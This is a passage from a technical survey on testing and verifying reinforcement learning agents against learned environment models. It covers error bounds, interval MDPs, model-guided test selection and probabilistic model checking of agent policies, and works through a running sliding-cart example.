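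However, a tester who can run every agent 500 times hardly needs a model. The comparison is more useful for frequent, harmless events, such as reaching the wet patch, because the tester can measure them fairly well in a few dozen runs. If the model predicts these correctly, its predictions about rarer events become more credible, though they remain untested.

Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model gives a fast step a 10% chance of reaching the wet patch instead of 20%, and puts the risk of a crash there at 11.25% instead of 5%. It still predicts 1.2% for the mixed policy. But it predicts 2.2% for a cart that always drives slowly, when the true figure is 1.0%, so the tester would reject a safe agent. Comparing several events under several policies makes such a coincidence less likely.

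A single score for the whole model has a similar weakness. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) knew the true models of their test systems, so they could compute a bisimilarity distance, which is 0 for models that behave identically and gives less weight to differences that appear later in a run. Their L* model of the large grid had a distance of 0.112, and the four probabilities they checked were within 0.022 of the true ones. Their model of the coin protocol had almost the same distance, 0.114, but did not capture the protocol's failure to agree at all. With their discount factor of 0.9, that failure has less than a quarter of its full weight because it comes so late in a run.

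### How errors add up over a run

None of these checks gives a limit on the model's error. To derive one, it helps to measure the error of a single step by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If a step can end only in a crash or a return to dry floor, and the model gives the crash a probability of 4% when the true probability is 5%, the distance is 0.01.

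Suppose that this distance is at most e for every state and action. Imagine the model and the real system running side by side from the same state under the same policy. It is possible to link their random outcomes so that, at each step, both move to the same next state except with probability at most e. As long as they stay together, an event such as a crash happens in both or in neither. The chance that they separate within H steps is at most e added up H times, so

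|P_model(event within H steps) − P_real(event within H steps)| ≤ H · e.

With 200 steps and an error of 0.01 per step, the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. A sharper version, 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, gives 0.87, which is hardly more useful. The error can reach this limit. If a system has a 1% chance of crashing at every step and the model assigns crashes a probability of zero, the true probability of a crash within 200 steps is 87%.

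To guarantee a probability to within 0.01 over 200 steps, e must be 0.00005. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 million visits to a state and action are enough to estimate a two-outcome transition that precisely with 95% confidence. Fewer visits are enough when one outcome is rare, but an outcome with a 5% probability still requires tens of millions. Marzari and colleagues describe a similar problem in methods that calculate which states a neural network policy can reach. These methods overestimate the set of reachable states, and the overestimate grows with the number of steps.

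Short runs are much easier. Instead of multiplying e by H, the tester can multiply the error for each state and action by the expected number of visits per run, and add up the results. The mixed policy drives on the wet patch 0.25 times per run on average, so an error of 0.01 in the crash risk there changes the policy's crash probability by at most about 0.0025. This calculation also covers runs of any length, which the cart's 2% limit requires.

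### The cart with no recorded crash

The tester doesn't know e and has to work from counts. Suppose the recordings contain 40 slow steps on the wet patch. If the true crash risk is 5% per step, the chance that none of them ended in a crash is 13% (0.95⁴⁰). The learned model would then give slow driving on the wet patch a crash probability of zero and predict that the mixed policy never crashes.

A safer approach is to replace the learned zero with an upper limit. After n visits without a crash, the 95% upper limit is the risk u at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05. For 40 visits, u is 7.2%. The mixed policy reaches the wet patch with probability 0.2, where it either crashes or returns to dry floor and starts again. If the other probabilities are known exactly, its crash probability is at most

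0.2u / (0.8 + 0.2u).

| Slow steps on the wet patch | Crashes | 95% upper limit on the risk | Highest crash probability per run | 2% requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% | 2.3% | Fails |
| 40 | 0 | 7.2% | 1.8% | Passes |
| 40 | 2 | 14.9% | 3.6% | Fails |
| 300 | 15 | 7.6% | 1.9% | Passes |

Even with no crashes, the mixed policy needs at least 36 visits to pass. A 5% risk produces an average of two crashes in 40 visits, and with that record the policy fails, although its true crash probability is only 1.2%. At this risk, a typical record is good enough to pass only after roughly 300 visits. Failing this calculation therefore means that the data do not yet show the agent to be safe.

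The pass after 40 visits also assumes that the other probabilities are known exactly. Suppose the 20% chance of reaching the wet patch is an estimate from 500 fast steps, 100 of which ended there. To be 95% confident that both upper limits hold, we need 97.5% confidence in each, which raises them to 8.8% for the crash and 23.8% for reaching the wet patch. The mixed policy may then crash in up to 2.7% of runs, so it fails even though the recordings contain no crash.

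### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP extends this calculation to a whole model by giving each transition a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the uncertainty as an opponent, called nature, that chooses the actual probabilities within these limits. A policy's guaranteed result is the one it achieves when nature chooses the probabilities that are worst for it.

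Robust value iteration computes this result by repeatedly updating the risk of each state. Suppose a slow step on dry floor leads to dry floor with probability 0.36 to 0.44, to the wet patch with 0.08 to 0.12, and to the goal with 0.46 to 0.54. The algorithm first gives each outcome its lower limit, which adds up to 0.90, then assigns the remaining 0.10 to the most dangerous outcomes first. The wet patch gets 0.04, reaching its upper limit, and dry floor gets the other 0.06. The worst-case probabilities are therefore 0.42 for dry floor, 0.12 for the wet patch and 0.46 for the goal. The algorithm does this for every state, recalculates the risks and repeats until they converge.

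*Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) notes that the model checkers PRISM and Storm both include this algorithm. Its simple sorting step avoids listing all of nature's extreme choices, which can be impractical. By a formula from Bahmani and colleagues, a single action with 21 possible next states can have about 3.9 million such choices.

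If all the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − β, then with at least that confidence the real system performs no worse than the robust calculation predicts. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves this for policies computed from learned models whose states consist of several separate variables, and notes that some earlier methods could not guarantee a valid lower limit on performance. The prediction is cautious because the calculation assumes that every probability is at the worst end of its interval at the same time.

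Intervals that include zero need separate treatment. Suppose a cart has to keep returning to a charger. If each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.1%, the cart will eventually get there. But if the interval starts at zero, nature can choose zero, and the cart may never arrive. Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. They show that the methods for ordinary MDPs largely carry over to stable models, even for requirements about what happens repeatedly. Unstable models need a more demanding analysis that treats nature as the second player in a game.

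If the recordings show no crashes in 40 visits, the interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to 7.2%. To check the cart's 2% limit, the tester can use the upper end as the worst case. But any other next state missing from the recordings might also be possible, unless the tester can rule it out on physical grounds. It would help to know the smallest transition probability in the system, as the sampling method of Brázdil and colleagues requires. If no possible transition were rarer than 1%, 299 visits without a crash would show with 95% confidence that a crash was impossible. However, testers of real machines rarely know the smallest transition probability.

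### Latent models with a provable distance

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez use encoders to give each raw reading a code, which serves as its state in their latent model. For discounted probabilities, their bound on the model's error reduces to γL_P/(1 − γ), where L_P is the average error in the predicted next state and γ is the discount factor.

Delgrange and colleagues make three assumptions for this result. The system must be an MDP in its raw readings, with no hidden conditions. It must also settle into a long-run pattern of visits, which they note is true of any task that runs in episodes. Finally, readings with the same code must have the same label, so that no state includes both crashes and safe situations. They ensure this by reserving part of each code for the labels.

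To estimate L_P, they run the simplified policy, record the probability p that the model assigned to each observed next state, and average 1 − p. Estimating L_P to within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps, or about 33,400 for their settings of ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005. A guarantee of one percentage point at γ = 0.99 would require estimating L_P to within 0.0001, which takes about 334 million steps.

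This estimate also counts ordinary randomness as error. For a slow step on dry floor, the cart's exact table would get an estimated error of 1 − (0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5²), or 0.58, although its true error is zero. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is an upper limit and that the true error will often be lower.

The table shows the results Delgrange and colleagues published in 2023 for their improved method, with γ = 0.99. The third column gives the estimated error multiplied by 99, as the bound requires. The last column gives the discounted probability of failure computed on the model.

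| Task | Estimated L_P | Bound on the difference | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.13 | 13.0 | 7.0% |
| Mountain Car | 0.38 | 37.9 | 0% |
| Cartpole | 0.40 | 39.6 | 3.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.54 | 53.4 | 3.5% |
| Acrobot | 0.65 | 64.3 | 0.2% |

All five bounds are far above 1, so they guarantee nothing about the predicted failures. The 2021 paper reports errors mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 and treats them as limits on the difference between the model and reality. But its own inequalities multiply these errors by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, so the resulting limits are too large to guarantee anything.

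L_P is an average, so even when it is small, the error could be 100 times as large in a state that accounts for 1% of the steps, and dangerous states are often rare.

The models may still be accurate. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), an agent crosses a grid of rooms with moving obstacles. The researchers train the simplified policy directly, so the policy they analyse is the one the agent uses. They report that the measured results were close to the model's predictions. This is encouraging, but the evidence is empirical and covers only the policies and rooms they tried.

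### Labels that hide history

Every calculation from counts assumes that each pair of state and action has one fixed set of probabilities. If a state's label omits something that affects the outcome, more data only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. For example, the sliding cart has two wet states, with crash risks of 5% and 30%. If the model merges them, 1,000 arrivals in each give a narrow 95% interval of about 15.8% to 19.2%, which contains neither true risk.

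Testers can look for this fault by grouping the visits to a state according to what happened earlier in the run. If the crash rate depends on the previous action, the state needs to be split. When the labels don't record the cause, as with worn tyres, testers can check whether crashes cluster in certain runs or on certain carts more than chance would explain.

Sometimes the only remedy is to record more of the system's state. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues had to include the state of each process's coin in the labels of the coin protocol, because a deterministic labelled MDP could not otherwise represent the protocol. They could do this because they had the protocol's full description, but a tester who cannot see inside the machine may have to add a sensor.

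### States that no run has visited

A state that never appears in the recordings has no counts, so confidence intervals can't reveal the model's errors there. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's main corridor, then discovers a shortcut it has rarely visited. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered also use it. Delgrange argues that the verifier should mark such a route as uncertified, and notes that current estimates of model error often assume that the agent has explored every state.

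A simple test is to set aside 299 runs of the agent and check whether any enters a state that the model lacks. If none does, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs under the same conditions would do so. Counting every such run as a crash then adds at most one percentage point to the calculated risk. The test works only if the abstraction can recognise unfamiliar readings, which plain k-means cannot. The result also does not apply to a retrained agent, which may enter such states on every run.

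### A system that changes

Counts that were accurate when recorded can become outdated as floors wear smooth, suppliers update firmware and traffic patterns shift. If the wet patch becomes three times as dangerous after the recording, the old data still produce a narrow interval around 5%, and the mixed policy still passes even though it now crashes in 3.6% of runs.

Holding out the most recent runs, instead of a random sample, gives the tester a chance to notice a change that began during recording. Detecting a later change requires new data, and waiting for crashes to reveal it is slow and damaging. Suppose the tester raises an alarm at six or more crashes in 40 slow steps on the wet patch, which would happen 1.4% of the time at the old risk. At the new risk of 15%, the alarm would go off 57% of the time. The mixed policy needs about 165 runs to take those 40 steps, and it crashes six times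 on average during them.

Quantities that vary before anything goes wrong, such as wheel grip or braking distance, can reveal a change much sooner. Delgrange proposes going further by recalculating the model's error continuously while the agent operates. If the safety margin became too small, the verifier would block risky policy updates and direct the agent to collect data where the model was uncertain. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. It builds partly on safe policy improvement, an existing technique that accepts a new policy only if it outperforms the old one under every model that fits the data. This technique needs a great deal of data and does not yet scale to large systems.

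## Testing the agent in situations the model selects

A model too inaccurate to use for verifying an agent can still help choose tests. Muškardin describes a complete method for doing this using the models that CASTLE learns.

### From the model to a test run

The tester picks a target in the model, such as the wet patch, and has a model checker compute the strategy that is most likely to reach it. Each test run then goes as follows:

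1. The program resets the system and follows the strategy.
2. If the run ends before the system reaches the target, the result is inconclusive.
3. Otherwise, the agent under test takes control at the target and keeps it until the run ends.
4. The agent passes if it reaches the goal. It fails if the run ends in a crash or another bad state, which can include running out of time.

Inconclusive runs take time, but they can't favour one agent over another because the agent hasn't acted yet.

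Suppose a tester wants to compare an agent that always drives a cart slowly with one that drives slowly on dry floor but fast on the wet patch. When runs start on dry floor, the agents crash in 1.0% and 5.0% of them, and the tester needs roughly 330 runs per agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When runs start on the wet patch, the crash rates are 5.9% and 30%, so roughly 45 runs per agent are enough.

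However, even the best strategy for getting the cart to the wet patch, driving fast, succeeds in only 20% of runs. The other runs end at the goal and are inconclusive, so 45 tests take about 225 runs. The saving is modest because both agents already reach the wet patch by themselves in 17% of runs. The saving is much larger when the agent rarely gets into the target situation by itself but a good strategy can reach it reliably.

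How the strategy reaches the target can also distort the result. With the sliding cart, for example, the strategy always arrives fast, so an agent that always drives slowly faces a 30% risk of crashing on its first step instead of its usual 5%. To avoid this, the tester can target a state of the model instead of a label, if the model has separate states for fast and slow arrivals. Muškardin's method targets clusters, each of which may cover several states. It also makes sense to restart any time limit when the agent takes over, and to let an agent with memory see the observations from before it took over.

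### Ranking situations by importance

Many agents, including those trained with the deep Q-network algorithm (DQN), estimate a Q-value for each action. This is the total reward they expect if they take that action now and follow their policy afterwards. Muškardin uses the spread of these values as the importance of a state s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum are over all actions a. If the spread is small, the choice of action hardly matters.

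For example, suppose the cart earns a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 for a crash, and its Q-values are accurate. If the cart normally drives slowly, the slow and fast actions have Q-values of 0.990 and 0.988 on dry floor, and 0.941 and 0.700 on the wet patch. The importance is therefore 0.002 on dry floor and 0.241 on the wet patch.

To rank the clusters, Muškardin runs the agent for 1,000 episodes and adds up the importance of all the readings in each cluster, so frequently visited clusters rank higher. The slow cart takes ten steps on dry floor for every step on the wet patch, but the wet patch's total importance is still about 12 times that of the dry floor.

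This ranking can miss dangerous situations because it relies on what the agent has learned. If the cart never learned during training that driving fast on the wet patch is dangerous, its two Q-values there are almost equal and the wet patch ranks low. Adding up the values also tends to rank common situations above rare ones, in which the agent has had less practice. Agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common algorithm, don't estimate Q-values for individual actions, so the tester has to take the values from another agent. A ranking computed by a model checker doesn't need Q-values, but it depends on the accuracy of the model.

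### When no agent could have avoided the failure

A crash during a test doesn't prove that the agent made a mistake. Even the best policy for the cart crashes in 5.9% of runs from the wet patch, and a moon lander that is falling fast enough will crash whatever the agent does. To recognise a mistake, the tester would need to know how well the best possible agent would do from the same situation, and testers rarely know this.

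Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, look for avoidable failures by testing an agent in two situations, one easier than the other. If a car gets past an obstacle but crashes on the same road without it, the crash was avoidable. This method requires only one agent, but somebody has to define what counts as easier. If the system behaves randomly, the tester also has to compare failure rates over many runs.

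Muškardin instead compares two agents by testing both from the same cluster. If one fails in 30% of tests and the other in 6%, most of the worse agent's failures were avoidable. If both fail in 30%, the failures may be mostly unavoidable, or the agents may share a flaw. For example, two carts that drive fast on the wet patch would crash about equally often, even though driving slowly would prevent most of the crashes. Similar failure rates are therefore not evidence that either agent is safe.

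### Two pairs of agents with similar rewards

Muškardin tried the method on Lunar Lander and Cartpole, which have clear failures such as crashing the lander or dropping the pole. For each task, Muškardin compared two publicly available agents, one DQN and one PPO, using the ten most important clusters as targets. The program improved the model's strategy for each cluster in up to six rounds of 100 episodes, then ran up to 8,000 tests, alternating between the agents.

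Muškardin compared the failure rates with Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both agents had the same true failure rate. A difference counted as significant if this probability was below 5%.

| Task | Mean reward, DQN | Mean reward, PPO | Clusters with a significant difference | Agent that failed more often in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
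| Lunar Lander | 280.22 ± 13.03 | 283.49 ± 13.74 | 8 of 10 | PPO |
| Cartpole | 200 ± 0 | 200 ± 0 | 6 of 10 | DQN |

A developer who looked only at the rewards would have had no reason to prefer either agent. On Lunar Lander, the PPO agent even had a slightly higher average reward.

Both Cartpole agents got a perfect score from the normal start, yet the failure rate from one cluster reached 92%. Muškardin checked that the agents also reach the clusters by themselves, and in those runs they evidently recover. Most likely, the strategy brings the cart into the cluster at positions or speeds that the agents rarely produce. With only 128 clusters for four sensor values, states in the same cluster can differ considerably. The tests therefore show how well the agents cope after something unusual, such as a push, and the 92% is not an estimate of how often an agent fails in normal operation.

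The Lunar Lander experiment also shows that a model needs little accuracy for this use. Muškardin chose the model with automatic features. Its own strategy had landed successfully in only 35% of runs, but the model could still bring the lander into the chosen clusters.

### How reliable the comparison is

All the importance values came from the DQN agents, so the choice of clusters may have favoured or disadvantaged them. Muškardin points out that PPO did worse on one task and DQN on the other. This makes a consistent bias less likely, but two tasks are too few to rule it out. The comparison also used only one trained agent per algorithm on each task, so the results don't show that either algorithm is generally safer.

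A significant difference can also arise by chance. With ten tests at the 5% level, there is a 40% probability of at least one false alarm even if the agents are equally safe. The stopping rule increases this risk, because the program repeats Fisher's test as results come in and stops as soon as the difference is significant. Ten checks at equal intervals would raise the chance of a false alarm in a single cluster from 5% to about 19%. More frequent checks raise it further, although Fisher's test is conservative with small samples, which offsets part of the increase. Stopping as soon as the result is significant also tends to exaggerate the difference between the failure rates.

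The overall pattern is still hard to explain by chance. If the agents were equally safe, each false alarm would be equally likely to count against either agent. The probability that all of them would count against the same agent would then be less than 1% for eight false alarms and about 3% for six. It is therefore reasonable to believe that the agents differ, but not to rely on the result for any particular cluster.

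A tester who repeats the method can avoid these problems by fixing the number of runs in advance and using a significance level of 0.5% for each of the ten clusters. With 4,000 runs per agent, this stricter test would still have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 12.6%. With that many runs, even an unimportant difference can be statistically significant, so the tester should also look at the failure rates themselves.

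### Super Mario Bros. and neuron coverage

Testers also need a way to judge whether a set of tests is thorough. One proposed measure for neural networks is neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the tests activate. Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) examined how useful this measure is for deep reinforcement learning agents in a preliminary study, *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*

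Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, tested an agent that played Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and pits. They selected tests from a learned MDP in several ways and measured both the failures found and the neurons activated. Intelligent selection found more failures but didn't necessarily lead to high neuron coverage.

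A tester who used neuron coverage to choose between sets of tests could therefore have kept one that found fewer failures, probably because a long, harmless stretch of the game can activate many neurons, while a failure may depend on a single jump. For an agent that makes a series of decisions, checking which situations the tests have covered seems more useful, and a learned model provides a list of situations.

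### Testing from the edge of a losing position

A tester can also find dangerous situations by searching the system directly, without learning a model. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano and colleagues, 2022) does this for Super Mario Bros. with a depth-first search, which tries actions until it reaches the goal or an unsafe state. After an unsafe state, it goes back and tries a different action. The search produces one successful run and the points on it where the search had to turn back from a dead end.

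At these points, called boundary states, the agent can still avoid failure, but some action may lead to a state from which failure is certain. On the cart, the only boundary state is the wet patch. The tests replay the successful run up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and then let the agent act. They never start from a state where failure is certain. The successful run shows one way to avoid failure, which partly solves the problem of unavoidable failures without a second agent. In a random system, though, that way may rarely work.

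If outcomes are random, the search has to repeat each action often enough for the rare outcomes to occur. For 90% confidence that an outcome will occur at least once, it takes 22 tries if the outcome has a probability of 10%, and 45 tries for the cart's rarest outcome, which has a probability of 5%. The tester has to know the smallest probability in the system, as with the sampling method of Brázdil and colleagues.

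The study tested three agents that differed in which moves they could make. Each test ran ten times, and the agent failed if it lost a life within 40 steps. In tests that started exactly at the boundary states, the agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the time, and the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary revealed more failures at places where the agent had passed the simpler tests. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a computing cluster.

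Agents with higher rewards usually failed less often. The correlation between reward and failure rate was −0.7 across all the agents, stages of training and sets of tests. But among the agents with little training, the safest one had the lowest reward. Average reward therefore gives a useful indication of safety, but it is not reliable enough to replace safety tests.

### STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which searches for whole episodes that end in functional faults, where the agent enters an unsafe state. The paper distinguishes these from reward faults, where the agent earns too little reward, and STARLA does not search for those. A functional fault can increase the reward, since a car that ignores stop signs may arrive sooner.

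STARLA uses the agent's training data to train a classifier that predicts whether an episode contains a fault. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines promising candidates, then searches for episodes that are likely to be faulty. To make the classifier's task easier, STARLA groups states by the agent's Q-values. Two states belong to the same group if, for each action, they have the same value of Q(s, a)/d after rounding up, where d controls how coarse the groups are. With the cart's Q-values and d = 0.1, dry floor becomes (10, 10) and the wet patch becomes (10, 7), so they stay separate.

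On Cartpole and Mountain Car, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing with the same number of episodes. It can also produce rules that describe when the agent fails. But grouping states by Q-values has the same weakness as Muškardin's importance ranking. If the agent assigns the same Q-values to a safe state and a dangerous one, STARLA puts them in the same group, and the classifier can't tell them apart.

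### MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues published in 2022, varies the starting state. It begins with a pool of random starting states, makes small changes to them and runs the agent from each changed state. If the agent fails, MDPFuzz records a fault. Otherwise, it adds the changed state to the pool if the agent earned less reward than before the change, or if the run differed from earlier ones. MDPFuzz treats this novelty as a form of coverage and measures it with a statistical model of all the states seen so far.

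The original evaluation credited coverage with finding more faults. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) found serious errors in the original code. On one task, for instance, the pool filled with the final states of runs instead of their starting states. The replication therefore included a new implementation, which ran on seven tasks with 5,000 tests each.

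MDPFuzz found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks, but a version without coverage always found at least as many as the full version. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the version without coverage found 175% more. On every task except a driving simulator, calculating coverage also took longer than running the tests. The replication tried 20 combinations of settings for the coverage model, and none justified using it.

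On Lunar Lander, unlike the other environments, all the methods, including random testing, did equally well. The agent failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. A check of four million evenly spaced starting states showed that the failures were concentrated in certain regions. Small changes to a failing state should therefore have led to more failures, but the search didn't benefit from this.

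In that experiment, MDPFuzz could vary only the initial push on the lander. A strategy computed from a learned model can also bring the lander into a chosen situation mid-flight. This is the best argument for learning an automaton when the tester can't set the system's state directly.

### Delta

Delta, the method in *Learning from the Test*, looks for reward faults by comparing the agent with a challenger. It first runs CureFuzz, another tool that varies starting states, to look for crashes. It then trains the challenger on recordings of these tests, which takes much less time than training the original agent, and searches for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward than the agent. The tester doesn't need to supply a second agent, which Muškardin's comparison requires, or have access to the agent's network.

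In two hours per task, Delta found an average of 2,518 such starts on five simulated tasks. On average, this was 50.2% more than the best of three other tools, MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and GMT, all run with the same challenger. However, those three were designed to find crashes rather than such starts.

The totals are also hard to interpret because any difference in reward counted as a fault, however small. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the challengers averaged 3,204 points and the agent 3,162, yet Delta reported about 1,739 faults. For random systems, Delta runs both agents five times from each start and compares them with a statistical test at the 5% level, so up to one start in 20 would count as a fault by chance even if the agents were equally good.

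*Learning from the Test* also treats a challenger's failure to do better as confirmation that the original agent is close to optimal. That conclusion is too strong, because the challenger learns only from the agent's own runs, which may not include the actions that would have worked better.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What it finds | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
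| Agent comparison with CASTLE | Recorded runs, a system that can be reset, a finite set of actions, Q-values from one agent | Clusters from which one agent fails more often | No other testing method |
| Search for boundary states | A simulator that allows the search to go back, a known smallest probability | Failures near the point of no return | Variants of its own tests |
| STARLA | Training data and Q-values | Episodes that contain an unsafe state | Random testing |
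| MDPFuzz | Control over the starting state, repeatable runs | Starts that lead to failure | Random testing, a version without coverage, Delta |
| Delta | Control over the starting state, recordings from earlier tests | Starts from which a challenger earns more | MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, GMT |

None of these studies compares a method that learns an automaton with one that doesn't. Muškardin reports leaving out STARLA because it is designed to expose as many failures as possible, whereas the CASTLE tests cover important situations, and because the two studies define failure on Cartpole differently. So it is unknown whether learning a model before testing exposes more failures for the same effort.

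A fair comparison would have to count the runs used to build the model. For Lunar Lander, CASTLE used 3,750 runs to learn the model, 1,000 to rank the clusters and up to 600 for each target, all before the first test. MDPFuzz could have run all 5,000 tests in its budget by then. For a single agent, a tester who can set the starting state should probably try the simpler methods first.

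## Verifying the agent's policy on the model

Tests show how an agent behaved in the runs tested. With a model of the environment, an analyst can also calculate how often the agent would fail over all possible runs. The analyst needs only the model and the action the agent takes in each state of the model, although finding those actions can be harder than the calculation itself.

### From a policy to a crash probability

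Suppose an agent drives the cart fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch. Only two rows of the cart's table then matter. They leave no choice of action open, so they form a Markov chain. Let x_D be the probability that the cart eventually crashes from dry floor, and x_W the probability from the wet patch. The probability is 1 in the crash state and 0 at the goal. In any other state, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

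x_D = 0.2 · x_W + 0.8 · 0

x_W = 0.95 · x_D + 0.05 · 1

Substituting the second equation into the first gives x_D = 0.01 + 0.19 · x_D, so x_D is 0.01/0.81, or 1.23%. The agent meets the 2% requirement. For an agent that always drives fast, x_W is 0.3 and x_D is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, so that agent fails.

| Action on dry floor | Action on the wet patch | Crash probability from dry floor | 2% requirement |
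|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0.99% | Passes |
| fast | slow | 1.23% | Passes |
| slow | fast | 5.00% | Fails |
| fast | fast | 6.00% | Fails |

Always driving slowly is the safest policy. The action on dry floor makes little difference, though, so whether a policy passes verification depends on its action on the wet patch.

A larger model works in the same way, with one linear equation for each state s:

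x_s = Σ P(s, π(s), s′) · x_s′,

where π(s) is the agent's action in s and the sum runs over all next states s′. The model checker first sets x to 0 in every state from which the agent cannot reach a crash. Without this step, a state that only leads back to itself would give the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

If the requirement covers a fixed number of steps, the model checker applies the same averaging once per step. The agent that drives fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch has a 1.00% chance of crashing within two steps, 1.19% within four and 1.23% within six, so nearly all of its risk comes early.

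The table puts the risk of a slow step on the wet patch at 5%. The equations also show that, if the rest of the table is right, this agent passes as long as the true risk is below 8.2%.

### Building the chain from a neural network

Looking up the actions by hand is impractical when a model has thousands of states. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does it automatically. COOL-MC queries the network for its action in the starting state, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the probability. Since the tool needs only the network's outputs, it works with any kind of network.

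The chain leaves out every state that the agent never reaches. For a simulated taxi, the full MDP had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. In a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles, the full MDP had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory. Fixing the agent's actions left a million states but only 29 million transitions, which Storm could handle. Building this chain took 52 minutes on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, and checking it took under four minutes. The tool failed on a version with three million states. Learned models of control tasks are far smaller, so size does not limit this method for them.

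Some agents choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The chain then averages the table's rows for that state, weighting each row by the probability of its action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) builds chains for such agents, again without restricting the kind of network.

### Asking the agent only where its choice matters

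The cart's verdict depends almost entirely on one decision, and the same is often true of larger systems. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) use this to reach a verdict from only a few of the agent's decisions. Their method, importance-driven testing, repeats these steps:

1. A model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of failure from every state, over all policies that agree with the agent's answers so far. At the start there are no answers, so the bounds cover every possible policy.
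2. A state passes if even its highest probability is within the limit. It fails if even its lowest probability exceeds the limit.
3. If the two bounds are close together in every state, the program stops. Otherwise, it ranks the states by importance, which is the difference in safety between the best and the worst action, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards.
4. The program asks the agent for its action in the highest-ranked states and deletes the other actions there from the model.

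For the cart, the first bounds from dry floor are 0.99% and 6%, so the 2% limit lies between them. The importance is 0.241 on the wet patch and 0.002 on dry floor. Muškardin's formula gives the same importance values for a cart with accurate Q-values, but here they come from the model.

The program therefore queries the agent's action on the wet patch. If the action is "slow", the bounds become 0.99% and 1.23%, and the agent passes. If it is "fast", they become 5% and 6%, and the agent fails. Either way, one query is enough, so the program doesn't need to check what the agent does on dry floor.

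Finding an unsafe action also changes the ranking. Once a query shows that the agent drives fast on the wet patch, the importance of dry floor rises from 0.002 to 0.01, because reaching the wet patch is now more dangerous. In a larger model, the queries spread outwards from a hazard in this way until they cover the whole region where the agent is unsafe.

### Three experiments with importance-driven testing

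The smallest experiment used a 7-by-7 grid with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. The agent can face four ways, so there are 196 states, and it was required never to enter the lava. After 33 queries, the method had classified every state, finding the agent safe from 145 and unsafe from 51. With randomly chosen queries, it needed almost all 196 on average. This agent had always started training from the same position. A second agent, trained from random positions, passed after one round in every state from which safety was possible.

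The next experiment used a drone that had to reach its goal without hitting a building or leaving the area. Its model had 25,517 states, and the required success rate was at least 95%. Pranger and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had designed to be safe, one for each of five levels of wind noise. The policies for the three lowest levels were safe wherever safety was possible. For the two highest levels, the method found 15 and 775 states in which the policy was unsafe although a safe choice existed.

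The random testing results show why this distinction is useful. At the second-highest noise level, random testing with a budget of 50,000 queries found 613 failures on average. Each test lasted at most three steps, so there were roughly 17,000 tests. If their starting states were evenly spread, only about ten tests started in one of the 15 states. Nearly all the failures must therefore have come from states where no policy was safe enough, or from bad luck in states where the policy was acceptable. Without the model, a tester could not have told which failures were due to flaws in the policy.

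The third experiment, on the video game Atari Skiing, had about 2.2 million states, so many that testing even just the important ones was slow. The program grouped important states into clusters of similar states and ran the agent from a fifth of the states in each. The whole cluster failed if any run ended in a collision and passed otherwise. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five and the total time from 127 minutes to 86.

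Clustering removes the guarantee, because a cluster can pass its tests and still contain an unsafe state. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe, five randomly chosen tests miss it 80% of the time. If five are unsafe, the tests miss all of them 29% of the time.

Saving queries is not always valuable. In the grid experiment, querying the network took only 0.1 of the 12 seconds, so querying all 196 states would have added little time. Pranger and colleagues did not compare their method with the obvious alternative of querying every state once and solving a single Markov chain. Importance-driven testing is most useful when each answer is hard to get, for instance because the tester first has to bring a real machine into the situation. The ranking is also useful in itself because it shows developers which decisions the agent's safety depends on.

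### From given models to learned ones

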